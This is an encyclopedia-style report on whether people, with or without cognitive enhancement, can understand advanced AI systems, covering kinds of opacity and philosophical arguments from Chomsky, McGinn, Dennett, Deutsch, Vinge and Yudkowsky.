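# Limits on human understanding of advanced AI, with and without cognitive enhancement

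## What it means for an AI to be opaque to people

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque to a person who cannot understand how or why it does what it does. The most familiar examples are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings adjusted by a training procedure rather than written by hand. As a network processes an input, it computes further numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the network can print out its activations, but they explain very little. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining these internal states and computations.

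Some writers hold that people will never catch up with advanced AI, and that parts of what it does will always look like magic, even to people with cognitive enhancement. Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's mental capacities by drugs, brain stimulation, genetic selection, brain-computer interfaces or external tools. The claim is hard to assess as stated because "magic" and "always" are imprecise.

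### Magic and the observer

The talk of magic goes back to the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose third law reads "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* traces it to a letter published in *Science* in January 1968. Clarke then included it in a footnote in the 1973 revision of his book *Profiles of the Future*. Why Evolution Is True's *Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law* (2014) reproduces the footnote.

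Calling a technology "indistinguishable" from magic implies an observer who cannot tell the two apart. The idea is much older than Clarke, as the University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* shows. In the thirteenth century, Roger Bacon wrote that the unlearned take many secrets of art and nature for magic. In Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court* (1889), a nineteenth-century engineer passes for a wizard at a medieval court. Twain's readers encounter the same devices as the courtiers but know how they work, so "magic" describes the courtiers' lack of understanding. With a teacher and some years of study, a courtier could also have learned the engineering, so something that looks like magic now need not always look that way.

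io9's *Technology isn't Magic* objects that the law is wrong on most definitions of magic. That is fair if the law is a statement about what technology is. Read as a remark about what an observer can tell apart, it survives.

People are also quick to call an ability "magic". A 2025 essay, *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, gives five human examples. Trevor Rainbolt can name the country in a photograph after seeing it for a tenth of a second. Stephen Wiltshire drew New York City on a sheet nineteen feet long after twenty minutes in a helicopter, with the right number of floors and windows. The chess player Magnus Carlsen has played ten opponents while blindfolded, the drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán ran his business from prison, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers over the telephone to surrender. The essay warns that if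 human intelligence can do this much, a far greater intelligence would do things that surprise people more.

Readers who commented on the essay disputed several of its examples. One quoted an account in which Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while Guzmán was in prison. Others pointed out that the Rainbolt video is a selection of his best guesses, that he credits practice for most of his skill, and that blindfold chess relies on the same ability to picture positions that any strong player needs. These objections weaken the essay as evidence about intelligence, but they are more informative about opacity than the examples themselves, because each feat seemed less impressive once someone explained how it was done.

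Experts' understanding has limits too. Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* quotes the Nobel laureate physicist Hans Bethe, who thought that the brain of his colleague John von Neumann marked him as "from another species". But other physicists could still study the rigorous mathematics that von Neumann supplied for quantum theory.

### Three readings of the claim

If opacity depends on the observer, a claim that AI is opaque must specify to whom, and it can do so in three ways. The weakest version is that some AI systems are opaque to unaided people today. A stronger version is that for every level of enhancement, there will be some later AI that is opaque to people at that level. The strongest is that some AI will be opaque to every person, however enhanced.

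Write O(a, h) for "AI system a is opaque to a person at enhancement level h", with h = 0 for an unaided person. The readings are then:

- First reading: there is an a such that O(a, 0).
- Second reading: there is an a such that, for every h, O(a, h).
- Third reading: for every h, there is an a such that O(a, h).

The second and third readings differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". The second implies the third, because a single system that was opaque at every level of enhancement would make both true. An example shows that the third does not imply the second. Suppose that the levels of enhancement and the AI systems are both numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and that a person at level h understands system a exactly when h is at least as large as a. System h + 1 is then opaque to a person at any level h, so the third reading is true. But everyone at level a or above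 understands system a, so no system is opaque to everyone, and the second reading is false.

This counterexample works only if enhancement can continue without end. Suppose instead that biology or physics sets a maximum level of enhancement, and that further enhancement never makes people lose an understanding they already had. Then an AI that is opaque at the maximum level is also opaque at every level below it, so the third reading is equivalent to the second.

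Several arguments for permanent opacity support only the third reading. The blog post *The Intelligence Trap* (2014) starts from the things an ape cannot comprehend and allows that technology might raise the human limit. It then describes a hypothetical AI with a limit slightly above the human one, which leads to another AI with a higher limit, and so on for ever. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a human mind can never fully understand other possible minds that have far more possible states, because its own number of states is finite. The argument also applies to an enhanced mind, which is still finite. But the mind it cannot understand is finite too, and a still larger one could outdo that. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026), a speculative argument from physics, concludes that interpretability must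 fall "for a fixed observer" as an AI's predictions approach the best that its environment allows, so its conclusion does not cover an observer who improves.

On the third reading, there is some possible system that people at level 5 could not understand. But people may have reached level 7 by the time somebody builds it, so this reading doesn't mean that people are always behind either.

### Understanding, verification and prediction

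How opaque an AI is also depends on how much "understanding" requires. A person understands a result when they grasp why it holds well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and say when it would fail. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm gives the example of someone who knows that an eclipse occurred but does not understand why. On the view he discusses, which goes back at least to Aristotle, this person lacks knowledge of the cause.

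The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives a more demanding account, in which understanding is a commitment to a broad, connected body of information that rests on fact, responds to evidence and supports nontrivial inferences. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) makes this account testable by proposing that whoever decides on the use of an AI system should show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict it, challenge what others say about it, and revise their own view. It also proposes a written list of what the person does not understand and whether those gaps matter. The paper drafts such tests for an imaginary robotics company, but no one has taken them so far.

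Of the five abilities, a person can have prediction without the others. Someone with a table of past eclipses may be able to forecast the next one without knowing that shadows are involved.

People can also verify that a result is correct without understanding it. For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, without knowing how someone found them. Park (2026) draws this distinction for mathematics in *Automation Without Understanding*: "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." By analogy, he notes that even if a hospital filmed every operation ever performed, nobody would attempt open-heart surgery relying only on the films. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* predicts that if a very capable system's strategy cannot be broken down into steps small enough for a person to grasp, people could check the system but never understand it.

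Under a very strict standard of explanation, opacity is almost unavoidable. Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. His example is a network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts and their weights would be useless to the applicant, while naming only the top two would be inaccurate, since the other ninety-eight also counted. But few explanations are complete in this sense. Elgin accepts "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are true enough for the purpose, and Barrett and colleagues build them into their method. By that standard, the value of the two-factor explanation depends on whether it lets someone predict which applicants the network would refuse. It gives a fair amount of understanding if it rarely goes wrong and the user knows where, but none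 if it goes wrong in many cases.

### Four kinds of opacity

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who wrote about computer simulations, defined opacity relative to an observer. In 2009, he called a system "opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" when X does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it (quoted in Zednik 2019, *Solving the Black Box Problem*). The same program can therefore be opaque to one user and clear to another, a point that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) also makes. An agent can lack this knowledge for different reasons, and four of them can be seen when a chess engine that plays far better than any human gives up its queen for no gain that the spectators can see.

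Opacity of access is the simplest case, in which people cannot see a system's workings or can see them only as unlabelled numbers. The engine's owner may keep the code secret. If the engine relies on a neural network, even the owner can read every number without knowing what the numbers stand for. Zednik notes that developers of such systems usually have all the values and are often the first to ask for more explanation. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes a trained network as fully transparent in the mathematical sense, although in general nobody can interpret the formula in terms of the thing it is about. The training method is not secret, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course often have to program it themselves.

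Suppose the engine displays its reasons. Yampolskiy imagines a chess program that justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. A beginner can check any single line of play. But if the opponent has three possible replies at each of eleven turns, there are 3<sup>11</sup>, or 177,147, lines to check, and at a minute each they would fill more than a year of eight-hour days. Checking a mate in thirty moves the same way would take about 130 million years without a break. This is opacity of length, where every step is easy to follow but there are too many for one person to hold in mind or check in a lifetime. Yampolskiy says that anyone could in principle rewrite a neural network as a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read and still not understand.

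Humphreys described this kind of difficulty in 2004, when he wrote that people cannot directly inspect most steps of many simulations. Philosophers disagree about its source. *Grounds for trust* (2019) contrasts his view, that opacity arises because scientific tools exceed human abilities, with the view that it is a symptom of poor software engineering. Humphreys also had a stronger notion, essential opacity, for what an agent *cannot* know. Zednik stresses that even this limit is practical. It depends on the agent's time, money and computing power, and better tools can change it.

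Opacity of concept remains even when people have unlimited time. A grandmaster might go through every line, agree that the engine's sacrifice wins, and still be unable to explain it with the ideas chess players use, such as an exposed king or a weak pawn. The engine's evaluation may depend on a pattern across the whole board that no player has a concept for. In a 2017 paper discussed in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado noted that a network's representations can have features that match no familiar concept, and asked whether some of these are permanently unknowable. If some are, they would be an example of what the philosopher Colin McGinn calls cognitive closure, in which a mind cannot grasp some property or theory because of the ways it forms concepts.

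Often, however, the missing concept is one that only some people have. Park recalls a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle using Fourier transforms, a standard tool for breaking a pattern into waves. The researchers could decode this method because they knew Fourier mathematics. Someone without that training would have seen the same numbers as noise.

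The right concept can also shorten a proof. In chess, recognizing that the king cannot leave the corner may rule out a hundred thousand lines of play at once, so whether a proof is too long for a reader can depend on which concepts the reader has.

The last kind is opacity of prediction. Nobody in the hall predicted the queen sacrifice. This opacity can vanish within minutes, as when the mate appears on the board and everyone sees the point of the sacrifice. It can also be absent where the other kinds are present. A spectator running the same engine with the same settings on a laptop may predict each move correctly without understanding any of them. Yampolskiy also distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability and incomprehensibility.

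### Opacity and incomprehensibility

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) draws a simpler distinction, between opacity and incomprehensibility, to examine whether a superintelligent system could ever hold legitimate political authority. He calls a system's reasoning opaque if people lack the tools to access it, which is an engineering problem that research may solve, and incomprehensible if human minds could not follow it even with full access.

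Even a simple program can be opaque to people if its developer keeps it secret. COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again, is a simple statistical model. Defendants could not examine its reasoning only because the developer claimed a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing, with written warnings about its limits.

Rost's "opacity" is thus close to opacity of access. His "incomprehensibility" fits opacity of concept well but opacity of length badly. He counts a judge's 200-page opinion as comprehensible because a diligent reader could get through it, but no reader could get through 130 million years of chess lines, even though a beginner could follow any single line. The difference matters for remedies because a team of people with computers can divide up a long argument, whereas each of them would have to acquire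 a missing concept.

It also matters for Rost's main inference. He expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible because its advantage would come from mental operations that people cannot perform. But an engine can beat every human player by examining more positions than a person could, even though a person could examine any one of them. That advantage comes from quantity and doesn't settle whether the engine uses concepts people cannot grasp. Rost acknowledges that his assessment would change substantially if the problem were only opacity, because the public's inability to judge the system's reasons would then be a technical failure that better tools might fix. Ruling that out would require showing that some of the system's operations differ in kind from anything a human mind can do.

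## Philosophical arguments that human minds have fixed limits, 1975–2020

Long before neural networks became capable, philosophers argued about whether some truths are beyond every human mind. Their examples came from nature, especially consciousness and free will. But if human minds do have fixed limits, an AI system could also work with something beyond those limits, which people could not understand however long they studied it.

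### The argument from biology

The linguist Noam Chomsky regards the existence of such limits as a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Humans are organisms, and their genes enable them to grow into a mature form.
2. Genes that make one course of growth possible rule out others. Whatever lets people grow arms, legs and a mammal's visual system also prevents them from growing wings or an insect's visual system.
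3. The mind is part of the organism, so the same should hold for mental capacities.
4. Some truths about the world therefore probably lie outside what people can understand.

Chomsky illustrates the third step with rats, which cannot learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, no matter how long they train, because they lack the concept. Humans cannot navigate as ants and bees do. He adds that people should be grateful for their limits, because an organism whose genes imposed no constraints would grow into a shapeless blob, and he thinks a mind without constraints would have no abilities either.

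*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) summarises the psychologist Steven Pinker's evolutionary argument for the same pessimism. Pinker argues that natural selection is economical and that our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to have children. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher also started from evolution, but concluded that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible. Neither argument is strong. Survival required an understanding of nearby, medium-sized objects, which is much less than Rescher's conclusion needs. Against Pinker, people understand the curvature of space-time, although none of our ancestors needed to.

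Chomsky's argument is weakest at its fourth step. The first three show that the human mind has a structure that excludes something, but what is excluded need not be a truth. Similarly, the structure of the human body keeps people from growing wings, but they can still fly in aircraft. Chomsky notes that people sometimes use instruments to match the feats of ants and bees.

A fixed structure can also be very general. Boudry and colleagues compare an adding machine, which has rigid limits, with a digital computer, which can run any program for which it has enough time and memory. If rats' minds are like the adding machine and human minds are like the computer, the rat's failure in the maze is poor evidence about people. But this is only an analogy, and someone has to show that human understanding is general in that way.

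### Problems, mysteries and bounded minds

In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. He later wrote of a "science-forming faculty", meaning the mental capacities people use in scientific inquiry. A mystery has a natural answer that this faculty cannot reach. The distinction depends on the species, so a mystery for rats may be an easy problem for humans.

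It is hard to tell a problem from a mystery, because a question that has resisted everyone for centuries could be either. One of Chomsky's historical examples shows the difficulty. In 1927, Bertrand Russell observed that nobody could yet reduce the laws of chemistry to those of physics. Chomsky points out that nobody could have done so with the physics of the time. Quantum theory then changed physics radically, and the new physics was unified with a chemistry that had hardly changed. Before that, the relation between the two sciences might have looked like a mystery, but it was a problem that required concepts physicists had not yet formed.

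In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) defended a more general thesis, which he called epistemic boundedness. It holds that constraints within the human mind limit which problems people can solve, and so what they can know. As Boudry and colleagues explain, his argument rests on the structure of any finite cognitive system rather than on evolution. That structure restricts the representations the system can process, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent.

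If Fodor is right, there are thoughts that every mind, including those of enhanced people and AI systems, cannot have. But his argument doesn't show that the thoughts of any particular AI are among those humans cannot have, and the AI's own limits might even be greater. At most, the argument supports the third reading of permanent opacity, on which people at each level of enhancement cannot understand some system.

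### McGinn's definition of cognitive closure

The standard definition of cognitive closure comes from McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property or an understanding of that theory. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats cannot, and people may be able to grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn's example is the property of being an electron, which is real even though monkeys cannot conceive of it.

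Closure can be relative or absolute. A problem is relatively closed if some kinds of mind can solve it and others cannot, as humans can do arithmetic and armadillos cannot. It is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. McGinn thinks most closed problems are relatively closed. An AI whose workings only another AI could understand would be an example of relative closure.

To show how closure might feel, McGinn describes a mind that can form only concepts copied from its perceptions. David Hume believed that human minds work this way. Such a mind could never conceive of atoms, so it could not explain anything that physics explains using atoms. But it might still notice that something needed explaining, and would then be puzzled for ever.

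McGinn believes that people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. They can look for the answer only through introspection or by observing the brain. Introspection acquaints them with their experiences but does not show how these depend on the brain. Observing the brain shows only things laid out in space, and no spatial arrangement seems to explain why anyone has an experience. McGinn thinks people conceive of things they cannot observe mainly by extending what they do observe, as when they picture a molecule as a very small object. Extending their picture of the brain in this way would only give them more things laid out in space. He argues that a freer kind of inference would not help either, because explaining physical data never requires more than physical properties.

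McGinn writes that our descendants will still be stumped by the problem, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. On this account, closure is an extreme case of opacity of concept, one that better memory and faster thinking would not fix.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) count a limit on knowledge as cognitive closure only if the obstacle lies in the would-be knower's mind, holds in principle, and is complete. Many limits do not meet all three conditions. Regions beyond the edge of the visible universe fail the first, because no mind in our location could observe them. Facts that people never discover for lack of time or money fail the second. By this test, neither opacity due to length nor a trade secret counts as closure.

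### Dennett on questions and answers

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) criticizes McGinn's view in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book *The Problem of Consciousness*. Dennett accepts that some phenomena may in principle defy human understanding forever, but objects that McGinn considers only what Dennett calls naked brains. Without pencil and paper, he writes, people could not grasp even long division, let alone calculus. He argues that anyone seeking the outer limits of human thought should therefore examine the concepts that new tools have made available, and he thinks McGinn neglected to do this for cognitive science.

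Dennett also rejects the comparison with monkeys. A monkey isn't baffled by questions about electrons, because it can understand neither the questions nor the answers, whereas people understand the questions that McGinn says they cannot answer. Dennett therefore asks for a real creature that definitely understands some question and definitely cannot understand the answer. McGinn's Humean mind fits the description but is imaginary. McGinn also mentions children, who may understand a problem without being able to formulate its solution, but they may gain that ability as they grow up.

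The demand is reasonable, but people often understand a question only in general terms. Anyone can ask why a chess engine gave up its queen. But if the answer depends on a pattern that no player has a concept for, nobody can ask the more specific question of why that pattern mattered more in this game than in the previous one. People would then be baffled by the move but as unaware of the pattern as a monkey is of electrons.

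Dennett also argues from Chomsky and Fodor's view that the human brain can parse, and so presumably understand, infinitely many sentences. He asks why, if people can understand every sentence, they could not understand the ones that state the solution to the problem of consciousness. Chomsky later answered a similar argument by distinguishing the infinite from the limitless. The infinite set of English sentences contains no Greek ones, just as the infinite set of integers leaves out most real numbers.

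Chomsky is right about the logic, but his examples also show how people get past such limits. English speakers can learn Greek. Mathematicians can construct the real numbers from the integers and state the theory of them in a few pages, even though no language has enough sentences to name each real number. Conversely, being able to parse a sentence does not guarantee understanding it. "The state vector is an element of a Hilbert space" is grammatically simple, but someone who has never studied quantum mechanics will learn nothing from it.

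### The universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch argues against fixed limits in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch says that if the brain lacks only speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If the supposed limit is of some other kind, he sees the claim as another way of saying that the world has no explanation.

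The first part of this reply relies on a result from the theory of computation. In the 1930s, Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given enough time and memory. We can then reconstruct the argument in four steps:

1. A person with pencil and enough paper can follow the rules of Turing's universal machine.
2. Such a person can therefore carry out any computation, given enough time.
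3. Whatever any mind does, including an AI, is a computation or can in principle be imitated by one.
4. So there is nothing an AI can understand that a person cannot.

The first three steps are widely accepted, although some philosophers dispute the third. The fourth does not follow from them. Suppose a clerk calculates by hand the output of a language model with seven billion weights, the network's adjustable settings. To produce one word or piece of a word, the model needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or fourteen billion operations. At ten seconds per operation, the clerk would need about 4,400 years. A million clerks sharing the work would need about 39 hours, ignoring the time spent passing figures to each other. They could all follow the rules correctly without any of them understanding why the model produced that word.

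The clerks can apply the model to new cases by repeating the procedure, but they do not understand it, because they could not explain its choice or predict when it would go wrong. A comment on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* similarly objects that what people mean by understanding has important features that the ability to run any computation does not capture.

Deutsch has an answer to this, because he claims more for people than universal computation. He calls them universal explainers, able to create new explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses. As well as filling in the sheets, a clerk of this kind would look for patterns in the figures, propose a theory of what some of them stand for and test it by changing a few. This describes much better how people come to understand things. But Turing's result is about carrying out computations, and no comparable theorem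 shows that people can find every explanation. Deutsch's evidence is the success of science since the Enlightenment.

Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed people to reproduce and that even most physicists cannot make sense of quantum mechanics. The second point also counts in Deutsch's favor, since physicists discovered the theory.

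A more serious difficulty is that limits on speed and memory may matter more than Deutsch allows. The commenter notes that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, and that people can neither add memory indefinitely nor erase their brains and load something else. Paper provides extra storage, but to understand an argument, a person must at some point hold several of its parts in mind together, and extra storage doesn't help with that. People get around this by learning concepts that combine many details into one item. For example, a strong chess player sees a castled king where a beginner sees four separate pieces. Deutsch's optimism is therefore justified only if somebody can always find such concepts and they are compact enough for a person to hold in mind.

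People can also fail to keep up with AI systems even if human understanding has no fixed limit. Suppose that people need twenty years to understand a system and that developers release a new one every year. People would eventually understand each system, as Deutsch predicts, but never the one in use, unless they learned to work faster or most of what they had learned about older systems carried over. For anyone deciding whether to rely on the current system, this is almost as bad as cognitive closure.

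### Having a theory and grasping it

"Understanding" can mean two different things in this debate. Vlerick and Boudry distinguish representational closure, the inability in principle to produce a true theory of something, from psychological closure, the inability to get an intuitive grasp of the true theory. This gives four possibilities:

| | People have an intuitive grasp | People have no intuitive grasp |
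|---|---|---|
| **True theory within reach** | The planets orbit the sun | A quantum particle is in a superposition of two places |
| **True theory out of reach** | People grasp a false theory and believe they have solved the problem | The true theory would baffle people even if someone gave it to them |

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of moving from one kind of closure to the other. He argues that people can never have the true theory of consciousness, but much of his evidence is that they find the problem bewildering. Physicists find superposition bewildering too, and their equations still give very accurate predictions. Similarly, mathematicians can work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, although probably none of them can picture one.

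The criticism is strong against the passages that Vlerick and Boudry quote from McGinn's 1993 book. It is less decisive against the 1989 paper, where McGinn uses claims about how people form concepts to argue that they cannot even arrive at the theory. Those claims are a problem too, since a quantum state is hardly a small version of anything people observe. Vlerick and Boudry also acknowledge that they have refuted only McGinn's argument, so human minds may still be closed to something.

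Philosophers also disagree about how much an intuitive grasp matters. Chomsky points out that for Galileo and his successors, a theory was intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a device that worked as the theory described. Gravity failed this test because it acts across empty space. Newton called such action "so great an Absurdity", yet his theory worked. According to Chomsky, scientists then quietly lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to having intelligible theories about it. Boudry and colleagues see the same kind of history as progress. They quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who notes that the moving earth and deadly microbes once seemed as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does now.

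Whether physicists understand gravity or have just stopped worrying about it depends on what understanding requires. A physicist can use Newton's theory to explain the tides, apply it to a newly discovered planet and say where it breaks down. That counts as understanding in the sense this report uses for AI systems, even though Galileo's demand for a mechanism has not been met.

The distinction is less useful for AI than for consciousness, because people can already have every number in a network without knowing what the numbers represent. Boudry and colleagues allow that research in any science could produce an accurate theory that no one can comprehend, and that outcome would be enough to justify pessimism about understanding AI.

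### Tools, metaphors and groups

Boudry and colleagues then ask how far people can extend their minds. Writing adds memory, and mathematical models let people do things an unaided brain could not, such as trace the behaviour of the climate. Groups can also understand more than any one member. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists detected in 2012, but the researchers understand it between them.

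People can also extend their intuitions. Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later built one metaphor on another by using the solar system as a model of the atom. The atom is not much like a solar system, but students still start with the comparison and then learn where it fails. With practice, physicists come to sense that a quantum calculation is wrong before they can say why. If human understanding has a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to resemble a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last, rather than a wall.

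Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reasoned that human brains had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects and would therefore never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has barely changed since. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares something a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of tools, present or future, would bring people closer to solving it.

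Nobody could meet that standard, so failing to meet it proves little. The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks, because it contains only the questions that people managed to ask, many of which they answered. By Dennett's own reasoning, questions that people cannot ask would leave no trace in it, just as monkeys, who cannot ask about electrons, would not count them as an unsolved problem.

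### When the thing to be understood is an AI

McGinn's argument was about consciousness, and most of it fails for neural networks. He says that people cannot observe consciousness by looking at a brain. But they can read every activation in a network, change some of them, and run the network again to see what changes. They can explain its behaviour without settling whether it has experiences, since on McGinn's own principle everything physical has a purely physical explanation. McGinn also concedes that mathematical concepts do not seem tied to perception or introspection, and he suggests that a mind that could think about the brain in purely mathematical terms might escape the human limit. People already think about networks in those terms, though they cannot think about their own experiences that way.

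If a neural network is too hard to understand, its developers can also train a smaller version or try a training method that leads to a simpler internal organisation, whereas nobody can redesign the relation between brain and mind.

Many AI systems also learn from human material. To predict text that people wrote, a language model has to track many of the distinctions the writers drew, and people already have words for those. This is a reason to expect its concepts to overlap a good deal with ours, but it is not a guarantee. A large body of text contains regularities that none of its writers noticed, such as small punctuation habits that identify an author. The reasoning does not apply to a program that learned a game only by playing against itself. Experiments are needed to determine whether models use concepts that people lack.

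The biological argument still applies despite these differences, because it does not depend on consciousness. Chomsky allows that a differently structured intelligence might find human mysteries simple and wonder why people cannot solve them. Such an intelligence could still help people who cannot understand its answers, just as a trail of crumbs can lead a rat through the maze even though the rat will never understand prime numbers.

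But the argument does not identify anything in a network that humans lack the concepts to understand. Each step of the network's computation is a simple operation, such as addition or multiplication, that a schoolchild could learn. If people cannot understand something in the network, it must be a pattern across billions of these steps. They might lack the right concept, or the pattern might have no description short enough for anyone to take in.

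## Arguments from prediction and complexity, 1993–2026

Chomsky and McGinn argued for limits on human understanding from the way human minds form concepts. Other writers have argued from more general facts, such as what it takes to predict a better thinker or how long a description of something has to be. Some of these facts are theorems, but a theorem limits what people can understand about AI only if its conditions hold for real AI systems.

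### Predicting a better player

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the problem in his own fiction. He wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence but never did. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, reprints Vinge's account.

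Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that forecasters face the same difficulty as science fiction writers, who he thought had been the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and called this event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded".

Vinge also distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which are like human minds but faster, from strongly superhuman minds, which are better in some way that speed alone cannot supply. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. People with enough time could follow the thoughts of a weakly superhuman AI, which would be hard to understand only because there would be so many of them. A strongly superhuman AI might also use concepts that people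 lack. But Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, and his dog analogy is not evidence that such a mind is possible.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later gave the point about prediction a more exact form. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997:

1. Suppose that someone could tell, in every position, which move Deep Blue would choose.
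2. That person could then play the same move.
3. They would therefore play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all of its moves.

The argument is valid under two conditions. The game must be too complicated for perfect play, since two people who have mastered tic-tac-toe can predict each other's moves well enough. The person must also make the prediction in their own head, "without machine aid". One reader of the article objected that people could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is possible, but it would take far too long, as it would for the clerks who calculate a language model by hand.

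The conclusion can also hold when a weaker player predicts most of the moves. Suppose the player guesses each move correctly 95% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all the moves right in a forty-move game is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%. The player would usually miss one or two moves, and those might decide the game.

People can often predict the result of a game better than they can predict the moves. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same probabilities. The observer would predict the next move of both programs identically, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, it has probably found something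 the observer missed, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably just a bad one.

An observer can predict that Deep Blue will win because its programmers wrote the criterion it uses to choose moves, and it has a record of choosing well. Training adjusts a neural network's weights to improve a score, but people still have to find out what the network will pursue in a new situation. People may still be able to tell that a design is intelligent without knowing its purpose. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. A visitor could recognise the cables as an efficient way to move electrical energy without knowing what the energy was for.

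A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* makes a more modest case for prediction. Other species have survived alongside people without grasping the richness of human behaviour, because they respond successfully to the few parts of it that matter to them. People might draw simple, useful conclusions about superhuman minds in the same way, though this would fall far short of understanding them.

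### Plans that rely on an unknown law

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a more general condition. An agent is cognitively uncontainable for a person in some domain if the person cannot keep all of its possible strategies in mind or say precisely what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice can easily contain it in the wider world because they know it will not knock the board over.

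Yudkowsky points out that a program can surprise people in this way even if it is less competent than they are overall, because it may find strange strategies by searching possibilities that people find hard to search. He thinks most anecdotes about the surprising behaviour of AI programs fit this description.

Strong cognitive uncontainability goes further, because the agent knows facts that people do not and can use them in a plan that people would not recognise as good even if they saw all of it in advance. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner.

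*Strong uncontainability*, a companion article, uses an air conditioner to explain how missing knowledge can keep people from predicting what a machine does. The machine compresses a vapour, which makes it hot, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The fluid then expands and becomes cold enough to cool the room. Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, would see only a loop of pipe with a box attached. Even a perfect blueprint would not help them foresee that it cools the room.

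The article gives arguments on both sides about whether people today are in a similar position. One argument that they are is that people in the tenth century had the same brains as people in the twentieth and still could not have foreseen the air conditioner. It would also be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. The opposing argument is that people know some domains very well. For example, chemists understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The answer may therefore vary by domain. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, so it leaves much more room for surprises than chemistry does.

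But a teacher could easily correct the observer's ignorance by giving them a hand pump, letting them feel it grow warm as it compresses air, and explaining the rest from there. The observer lacked a fact about nature but was able to learn it. The companion article leaves open whether a superintelligence would have abilities that nobody could explain even to people who had seen them at work. People would then be like a chimpanzee looking at an air conditioner, which no lesson could teach it to understand.

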